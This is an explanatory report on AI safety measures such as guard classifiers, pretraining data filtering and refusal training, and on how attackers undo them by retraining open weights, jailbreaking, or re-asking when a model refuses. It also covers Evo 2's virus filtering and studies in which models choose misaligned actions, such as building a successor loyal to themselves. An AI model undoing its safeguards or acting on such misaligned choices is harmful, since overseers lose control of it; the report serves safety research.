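| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 32.5% | 46.3% |

Training added 11 to 14 points, while the sixfold difference in size changed scores by less than half a point before training and about three points after it. Both trained models scored slightly higher than the much larger gpt-5-thinking, which got 43.2 per cent. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user messages, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both.

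### A safer system around the same model

Rao and colleagues also added WildGuard to Tulu 2, a chatbot with little resistance to jailbreaks. This cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 79.8 to 2.4 per cent, while the share of harmless requests refused rose only from 0 to 0.4 per cent. The attacks resembled those in WildGuard's training data, so new kinds of attack would probably succeed more often.

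The guard did not make the chatbot itself any less willing to help with harmful requests. Rao and colleagues also tested a safety-trained version of Tulu 2 without a guard, and attacks on it succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time. To a user, the guarded and safety-trained versions would look almost equally safe, but the guarded version relies on a separate program that somebody has to keep running, while the safety-trained version's safety comes from the model's parameters.

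That matters for any rule based on safety tests, because testing a chatbot together with its guard reveals little about the risk once the chatbot's weights are published. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can pass every message through the guard and replace the guard when attackers find a way round it, so it is fair to test that service with the guard switched on. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the chatbot without the guard. Even OpenAI, which offers its guards for free, notes that developers decide "how, if at all," to use their verdicts.

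A guard can make the model itself safer if developers use it in training. Alibaba did this with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, using Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward. When the reward counted only safety, the model learned to refuse 96.6 per cent of prompts on a test made up mostly of harmful ones. When the reward also favoured helpful answers and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3 per cent, lower than before the training. The share of safe responses rose from 64.7 to 98.1 per cent as judged by WildGuard, and from 47.5 to 86.5 per cent as judged by a large Qwen model. Because the improvement is in the weights, copies of the model keep it, although a determined user could try to train it out.

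## Models trained on filtered data

Filtering the pretraining data is the strongest technical argument for targeted training. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who retrains one to stop refusing can use whatever dangerous knowledge it has.

### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but not the specialised facts that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter has two stages:

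1. A program searches each document for 6,178 terms, such as the names of particular viruses and laboratory techniques. A large language model picked these terms out of papers on hazardous subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data, and about 92 per cent of documents pass this way.
2. A classifier with about 0.4 billion parameters reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain hazardous knowledge. The filter drops those that score above a threshold.

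In tests, the word search caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier returns many of those harmless documents to the training data. Building and running both stages took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train one model.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that the word search flagged. For the "weak filter" model, they also used the classifier in the last phase of training, which consists of 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They replaced the removed documents with others, so the models' training text differed in content but not in amount.

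The main test was a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 items that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

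| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, the model trained with the weak filter beat guessing by half as much as the unfiltered model did. General ability hardly changed.

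To check whether the filtered models were just worse at multiple-choice tests, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 practice questions covering general subjects. Both improved by about two points on the hazardous questions and the gap between them stayed the same, which suggests that the filtered model didn't know the answers.

### How much retraining the models withstood

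Someone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it what it missed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training each model twice on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted the attack substantially better than any model with safeguards added after pretraining. Attackers had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

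One safeguard compared with filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It worked about as well as filtering before any retraining, but failed quickly once the model was retrained, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Retraining on the same articles did nothing to restore the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

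Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier research, but not much for an attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, or 34 chip-hours, which is about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one of the models. The researchers acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good text to train on, and note that the papers and questions they used had cost their creators more than $200,000 to put together. That offers some protection against an amateur, but the papers came from PubMed, a public database of medical research, so a biologist who knew what to look for could collect similar ones.

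Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered models did well when given a paper summary containing the answer to each question. Circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

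O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That holds for simple factual questions but is less reassuring if the model can also explain the paper to a beginner or work out why an experiment failed. Their tests didn't cover that kind of help, and their models probably couldn't have given much of it.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

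Filtering alone has worked less well for harassment, fraud and most other things chatbots refuse than for hazardous biology, which is a narrower category made up of facts.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. They used classifiers to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and then changed the training data in four ways:

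- They had a language model rewrite text that scored from 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm. A web page offering a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.
- They turned text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other party refuses and explains why.
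- They turned those conversations into articles of the kind a teacher might use in a lesson on ethics.
- They scattered a special marker through unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure looks at several possible continuations and discards the half that are most likely to lead to the marker.

The model then had ordinary instruction training, including examples of refusals. After this, models with and without the special pretraining did about equally well. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety but can still weaken a model's refusals. The published difference in attack success rate, 38.8 per cent without the special pretraining and 8.4 per cent with it, appeared only after this fine-tuning.

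| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethics lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model easier to attack. The researchers say this is because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. All of the improvement came from what they added. The markers helped a great deal, but part of their benefit depends on the search procedure, which anyone running their own copy of the model could leave out.

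Mathematics problems are also a mild test. O'Brien and colleagues retrained a filtered 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same project on 3,900 harmful answers. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt this way than the unfiltered version, and it was substantially easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They didn't test the full SafeLM recipe, so these results are stronger evidence against filtering out toxic text than against rewriting it.

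SafeLM kept its general ability, and it was no less helpful than the ordinary model on a test of 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

### Changing how AI appears in the training text

Pretraining data also includes a lot of text about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive chatbots. If developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant, it might behave like the AIs in those texts.

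*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

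The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article and podcast questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, before any instruction training.

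| Pretraining data | Questions from articles and podcasts | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the improvement carried over to the textbook questions. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over.

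With two options, a model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model did so 45 per cent of the time, so it may have had little tendency either way. The result is better evidence that training text can teach a model to choose the aligned action than that ordinary web text makes models favour the misaligned one.

The benefit remained after instruction training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the instruction training contained few examples of the situations in the test, so better-targeted training might have closed much of the gap.

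A developer can use this method without training a new model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples were included throughout. The added text lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

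These questions are a simple measure of default behaviour. The models were too weak to be tested on carrying out a plan, and a model that picks the right option may still act differently when it has tools and a long task. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general.

### The case for keeping some toxic data

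Tice and colleagues found that, after instruction training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Earlier research on toxic language suggests a reason for this seemingly odd result.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text. The table shows average toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

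| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic at first, but every correction then left it less toxic than the model trained on clean data. Strong steering reduced its toxicity to a very low level but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering barely worsened its predictions, and the weakly steered 4chan model was both less toxic and better at prediction than the clean model with strong steering.

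The researchers think a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. They think more examples give the model a more distinct representation, which is easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on more of it.

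Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10 per cent of the training data, and it rose with larger shares. Li and colleagues also report that the toxic data made the strongly steered model harder to jailbreak, with attacks succeeding 38.5 per cent of the time instead of 46 per cent. They used only 200 prompts, so the difference could easily be chance.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge and not for propensities, which would explain why these results seem to contradict the biology results. A model needs no specialised facts to write an insult, and can put one together from ordinary words even if its training data contained very few insults. Being able to recognise insults also helps it avoid writing them. But a model whose training data never mentioned which mutation helps a virus spread can't report it, even if it doesn't refuse the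 request. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits their own tests of the filtered 1.7-billion-parameter model as well as the results on SafeLM and 4chan.

A developer may still want a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about, since otherwise it will often give a confident wrong answer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether models can be trained to do this, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others.

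A model trained on data with only the medical words and phrases removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and it still answered other questions. When whole documents were removed instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think the task is easy for the first model because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic writing mostly uses familiar words, so the same method wouldn't work for it. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. This would matter to a developer who wanted to allow some questions on a subject and refuse the rest.

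### Whether being small helps

None of these methods requires a small model. Researchers used small ones mainly because each experiment involves training several models from scratch. In every comparison so far, the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data were the same size, so size can't explain the improvement.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. On the multiple-choice questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, their unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 43 per cent. Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 52 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 65 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the other models' much longer training. They therefore tested filtering on a model that would have had limited knowledge of the subject even without it.

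Rathi and Radford provide the best evidence on model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones, and compared two kinds of filter. One removed whole documents about medicine. The other filtered individual tokens, so it could keep an article about a footballer's career but blank out a sentence about his knee surgery.

They measured each filter's effect by working out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this was about a thirtieth of the filtered model's training compute with document filtering and less than a seven-thousandth with token filtering.

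Those ratios can be converted to model sizes. If parameters and training text grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so dividing compute by 30 divides parameters by about 5.5, and dividing it by 7,000 divides them by about 84. In medicine, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on document-filtered data was about as good as an ordinary model of 330 million parameters, and the one trained on token-filtered data was about as good as an ordinary model of 21 million. The last figure is less certain because the experiment included no model that small.

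Both filters had a greater effect on larger models. Filtered models still got better at predicting medical text with size, but they improved more slowly than unfiltered models. A developer who filters a very large model's training data can therefore expect the model to be much worse at the filtered subject than it would otherwise be, but possibly better than a small filtered model.

The retraining needed to restore a filtered model's medical ability, as a proportion of pretraining compute, fell as models got larger. A leading method for removing knowledge from finished models weakened even faster with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing that method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered by document and found a much bigger advantage. They used a narrower subject and compared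 filtering with different safeguards, so the two results don't conflict directly, but the smaller advantage is a reason not to treat "ten times more resistant" as a general rule.

These models are tiny by current standards. If the largest was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, its training took roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/25,000 of the EU's threshold. The trend might well continue up to that threshold, but the experiment doesn't guarantee it.

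### Evidence from developers

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers report that scores on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on standard tests. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and they report the fall as a 33 per cent reduction in the margin above that.

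That is a modest effect on a model that knew little of the material to begin with. The researchers describe the model's size only as "medium", so the result doesn't show that the trend holds at any particular larger size. They also didn't test whether retraining could restore the knowledge.

Their most useful finding may be that a classifier can do well in tests and still filter badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the most accurate of their classifiers on artificial test documents. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a small classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data answered slightly more weapons questions correctly than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier filtered better alone, and Sonnet's check probably failed because the real training documents were too different from the artificial ones.

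OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do such filtering but reveal very little about their pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues similarly complain that none of the developers that had mentioned filtering by then had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that it worked.

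### Whether a larger model could work out what was removed

A sufficiently capable model might reconstruct missing knowledge from the remaining data. A milder problem is that it can learn from the small amount of material the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that contained a few French phrases. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so a filter that misses one document in fifty may be good enough for a small model but not for a large one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review, lists as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

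A harder task for a model is to combine facts that it learned separately. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether models could act on descriptions they had read in training, without any examples to copy. They failed until the researchers added many paraphrases of each description, after which the larger GPT-3 and LLaMA models did better than the smaller ones. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models could infer facts that were only implicit across many training documents. By contrast, *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it tested were poor at combining separately learned facts, mainly because they had trouble recalling the right ones.

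These studies are old, and their models were far weaker than current ones. *Taken out of context* also didn't let models reason in writing before they answered, which current models do routinely. So the studies probably understate what a large model could now reconstruct.

How well filtering works depends on the subject. It should work fairly well for facts discovered in a laboratory, because neither a person nor a model can deduce the result of an experiment with a virus from a general biology textbook with much confidence. It is much less promising for hacking, because a developer would have to filter out much of programming as well.

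### The cost of filtering

The compute needed for filtering is not an obstacle for large models. The compute for scanning the training text depends on the amount of text, while the compute for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. If scanning takes 0.8 per cent of the compute for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it would take about 0.08 per cent for a model ten times as large trained on the same text.

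The effect on general ability is less certain. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studied filtering for quality, not safety, found that a language model sometimes does best with no filter. A filter for one narrow subject removes far less useful text than a general one, but the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* still removed more than 8 per cent of documents, most of which contained nothing dangerous.

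Small models have an advantage when a filter fails, because they are cheaper to retrain. A developer may not discover the failure until the end of a training run, and the only complete remedy is to start again. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract, which paid for enough runs to compare several filters. A company training its largest model can't repeat the run each time it wants to adjust the filter's threshold.

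## Small models that are dangerous because of their training

A developer can train a model specifically for something harmful, and such a model can do damage at almost any size. DeepNude, published in 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nude images and could do very little else. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) says that it was a variant of a lightweight image model and that people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. Copies appeared elsewhere after the original site closed, and criminals have used the fake images for extortion.

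DeepNude has already caused harm. The evidence on chemistry, biology and hacking is harder to interpret because it mostly concerns what models can propose or predict.

### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues at an AI drug discovery company described an exercise with one of their own models. The model proposed molecules and scored them, and its scoring normally penalised predicted toxicity. For the exercise, the researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity. In under six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX.

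The researchers prepared the exercise for a 2021 arms control conference. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of that conference series, calls such developments a wake-up call. But nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not that the molecules were toxic.

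That seems right, and there are other reasons not to read too much into the number 40,000. Toxicity predictions can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike any that scientists have tested. Someone with a molecule's structure would still have to work out how to make it, obtain the ingredients and avoid being poisoned in the process. People could also already learn about VX without a model.

The exercise is still strong evidence that a regulator could not tell from a model's size whether it was being used to find medicines or poisons, since this model had the same number of parameters in both cases.

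### Evo 2 and the viruses left out

Evo 2 is a DNA model that works much like a language model but predicts the next letter of a genome instead of the next word. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes how its developers, led by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. They then published its parameters, which number 40 billion in the largest version. Biologists can use it to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation.

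Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses that infect complex organisms, such as humans, other animals and plants. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that they did this to prevent misuse and that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when prompted for viruses that infect humans. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the omission also made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses.

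Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, retrained the 7-billion-parameter version. It regained the ability to model a virus in under an hour on one graphics chip when the new training data included that virus's close relatives. When the data included only distant relatives, it regained part of the ability in one test and none in another.

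Retraining also improved Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect human viruses. Their correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, approaching that of a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. Even 0.16 is a weak correlation, so neither model predicted the effects well. Designing a working virus, let alone producing one, also requires much more than predicting the effect of a mutation.

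Evo 2's developers didn't publish a version trained with the viruses left in, so nobody knows how well it would have done. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with smaller models, training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some with viral proteins and some without.

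The filter weakened predictions about mutations in viral proteins more as the models grew, but it hardly affected predictions about other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99 per cent as much on other proteins. The protection was uneven, though, because one family of viruses accounted for most of the lost performance.

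The filter was also cheap to undo. Retraining restored the largest model's performance for about $80 at most, assuming the attacker had suitable data. The cost rose with model size, so a filter on a model as large as Evo 2 might be harder to undo, but the trend gives no reason to expect that it would become expensive for a serious attacker. Leaving out the viruses made Evo 2 safer when people use it as downloaded, but did much less to stop someone with a little money and some expertise in both biology and machine learning.

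### A lower threshold for biology

Training the largest Evo 2 model took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 40 billion parameters × 9 trillion tokens, counting each letter of DNA as one token). That is about a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of the general threshold of 10^26 in the US executive order of October 2023.

The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. Training Evo 2 took about 22 times that much compute. Developers of models above either threshold had to report to the government on matters such as security and safety tests, but the order didn't stop them from training or releasing a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's developers announced the model.

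| | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the 10^23 biology line | Compared with the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times as much | about 1/5 |
| Training Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model | 5.7 × 10^21 | about 1/18 | about 1/1,800 |
| Retraining that protein model on viruses | up to 2.4 × 10^19 | about 1/4,000 | about 1/400,000 |

It made sense to set a much lower compute threshold for biological models. Most of a general-purpose model's training covers subjects unrelated to viruses, while a biological model trains only on biology, so it can become useful to a specialist with far less compute.

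But the threshold was based only on how much data and compute a developer used, and Evo 2's safety depended on which data it was trained on. Restoring the viral data while keeping the total amount of data the same would not have changed the compute figure. The largest protein model in the table fell well below the threshold and still learned enough about viruses for the filter to make a difference. The drug-design model worked with chemical structures, so the biology threshold wouldn't have covered it however much compute it used.

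A regulator could have caught more models by lowering the threshold to 10^21, but would probably have had to read reports on many harmless academic projects. No realistic threshold would have caught the retraining. The 10^23 threshold is easier to defend as a way to decide which developers to question about their data.

### Fraud and disinformation on cheap hardware

Puri, of the research organisation RAND, argues more broadly that many campaigns of fraud and disinformation need no specially trained model, because an ordinary small one (under 30 billion parameters) will do. Puri found from the published test scores of more than 5,000 open models that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Developers can train models to do well on such tests, as Puri acknowledges, so real ability may have spread more slowly.

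The estimate of how much compute a harmful campaign needs has four steps:

1. Puri takes a real case and counts what the criminals or propagandists produced. One is a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets over two weeks around the Brexit referendum.
2. Measurements on a V100, an older data-centre chip, show how many operations a small model needs to produce each piece of text, image or speech.
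3. Puri adds up the pieces many times over, varying such things as the length of the posts and the size of the model, to get a range.
4. To allow for anything missing from the simulation, Puri extends the range tenfold at both ends.

Ten V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the top of the range for every campaign studied, including personalised email fraud, voice cloning and the mass production of fake nude images.

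Puri then estimates that five ordinary uses of AI each take more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore disrupt a lot of legitimate business and research.

The published figures don't quite support this. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter per token. In Puri's smallest version of the Brexit campaign, a 2-billion-parameter model writes 50,000 50-token posts, which takes about 10^16 operations. In the largest, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 100-token posts, which takes about 6 × 10^17. The table compares this range with Puri's estimates for ordinary work.

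| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls at a 20-seat call centre for a day | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for fraud for a day | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 1 million to 10 million |
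| Writing the Brexit campaign's posts | 10,000 to 600,000 |

The campaign takes more compute than the call centre or the email screening, and its range overlaps with the ranges for driving and protein research. But the email figure contains an arithmetic error. A thousand employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, comes to 10 million tokens, not Puri's 800,000. With that corrected, email screening takes about 10,000 trillion operations, the same as the smallest version of the campaign.

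These corrections don't change the main conclusion. A limit of 10,000 trillion operations, just low enough to block the smallest version of the campaign, would also block the protein research and the advertising system.

A more serious problem is that Puri's figures measure the compute needed to run models, while the thresholds in EU and Californian law are based on the compute used to train them. Lowering a training threshold would not stop anyone from running a model they had already downloaded. It also wouldn't necessarily disrupt legitimate work, since these laws impose duties on developers and don't cap anyone's use of AI. Puri's comparison is more relevant to export controls on chips, which the paper also discusses. Neither the V100 nor the high-end Apple chip that Puri considered was under export control.

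Compute may never have been the obstacle to these crimes. The Brexit accounts posted their tweets years before anyone had a capable chatbot. The email fraud is based on a 2015 case in which a company lost over $46 million, and the simulation assumes that the attacker has already got into the company's email accounts, which is surely harder than writing the messages. Limits on compute won't prevent these crimes because they need so little of it, but we can't infer from this how much worse a small model makes them.

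Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. Puri's evidence on fraudulent email is less direct, because it comes from Claude 3.5. Puri applies it to small models because several with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a popular ranking of chatbots.

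### Confirming a flaw and finding one

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 after reporting that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. If small open models could find the same flaws, limiting access to the large model would achieve little.

Some people thought an early test had shown this. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and showed it to eight cheap models, most of them open. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. Results were much worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B classed the code as sound. News coverage, such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos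 crumbles*, overstated the results.

Fort had already done the hardest part of the search by choosing which code to show the models. Fort acknowledges this and argues that a well-designed system can choose the code, so the system matters more than the model. Fort's company, AISLE, sells such a system and has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, but it used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

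After a reader asked whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw had been repaired, Fort gave six models both versions of the code three times each. All six flagged the faulty version every time, but three also flagged the repaired version every time, and two others flagged it at least once. Only gpt-oss-120b never flagged the repaired version.

False alarms are a serious problem in a real search because most code is fine. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags half of the sound functions will produce about 5,000 warnings, of which only one in 500 will be real. A test that showed the model only a single faulty function would not reveal these false alarms.

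David and Gervais (2026) set a harder task in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the whole file containing a flaw (in one case two files), without saying what or where the flaw was. Each model had three attempts at each of six flaws associated with Mythos.

| Model | Flaws found in 18 attempts | Other problems reported or wrong guesses included, total reports | Cost |
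|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 16 | $61 |
| Claude Opus | 1 | 16 | $88 |
| Kimi K2 (open) | 0 | 21 | $3.50 |

The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result may be weak evidence about newer Claude models.

Kimi K2 was tested in both studies. It recognised the FreeBSD flaw when Fort showed it the right function, but missed it in all three attempts when it had to search the files. It also identified most of the OpenBSD flaw in Fort's test, but missed it every time in the other study, where the faulty routine took up 179 lines of a 4,461-line file. The prompts differed, and the versions of Kimi may have too, so the comparison isn't exact, but confirming a flaw was clearly much easier than finding it.

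Kimi was also cheap enough to run about 300 times for the price of GPT-5.5's 18 attempts, and 18 failures don't rule out a success rate of several per cent. Fort similarly argues for searching widely with cheap models. That could work, but somebody would have to pick out the real flaws from hundreds of wrong reports.

### How far ahead Mythos was

The next step after finding a flaw is building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?* compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and building an exploit to making a lockpick that uses that weakness.

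Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review published in June, reached different conclusions about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and its ability to find flaws. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of building exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The best models had nearly maxed out every good test it had for finding flaws. Organisations with access to Mythos reported far more serious flaws after its release, but they had also started spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws and that Mythos's main advantages there were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

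Epoch AI cites Fort's test to support that conclusion. The curl result is better evidence because Mythos had to search real code that other AI tools had already checked.

Open models were well behind closed ones on exploits at first. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the open GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models on its own hacking tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but this hardly hindered the testers, who just asked again.

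The gap soon narrowed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's record on real software, reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, built complete browser exploits in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. The survey counts a model as discovering flaws only if it finds real ones without being pointed to a candidate. Open models were doing this without human help by April 2026. In October, a system using DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched a company's code, and 94.5 per cent of its reports proved correct.

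Open models can now find flaws unaided, but the ones that can are large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its pre-training compute was just under the EU's threshold, so a model can be very large and good at finding flaws without clearly exceeding that threshold. Small general-purpose models still seem weak at long attacks, judging by how far Haiku 5.5 fell behind Opus 5.5 on multi-stage hacking challenges.

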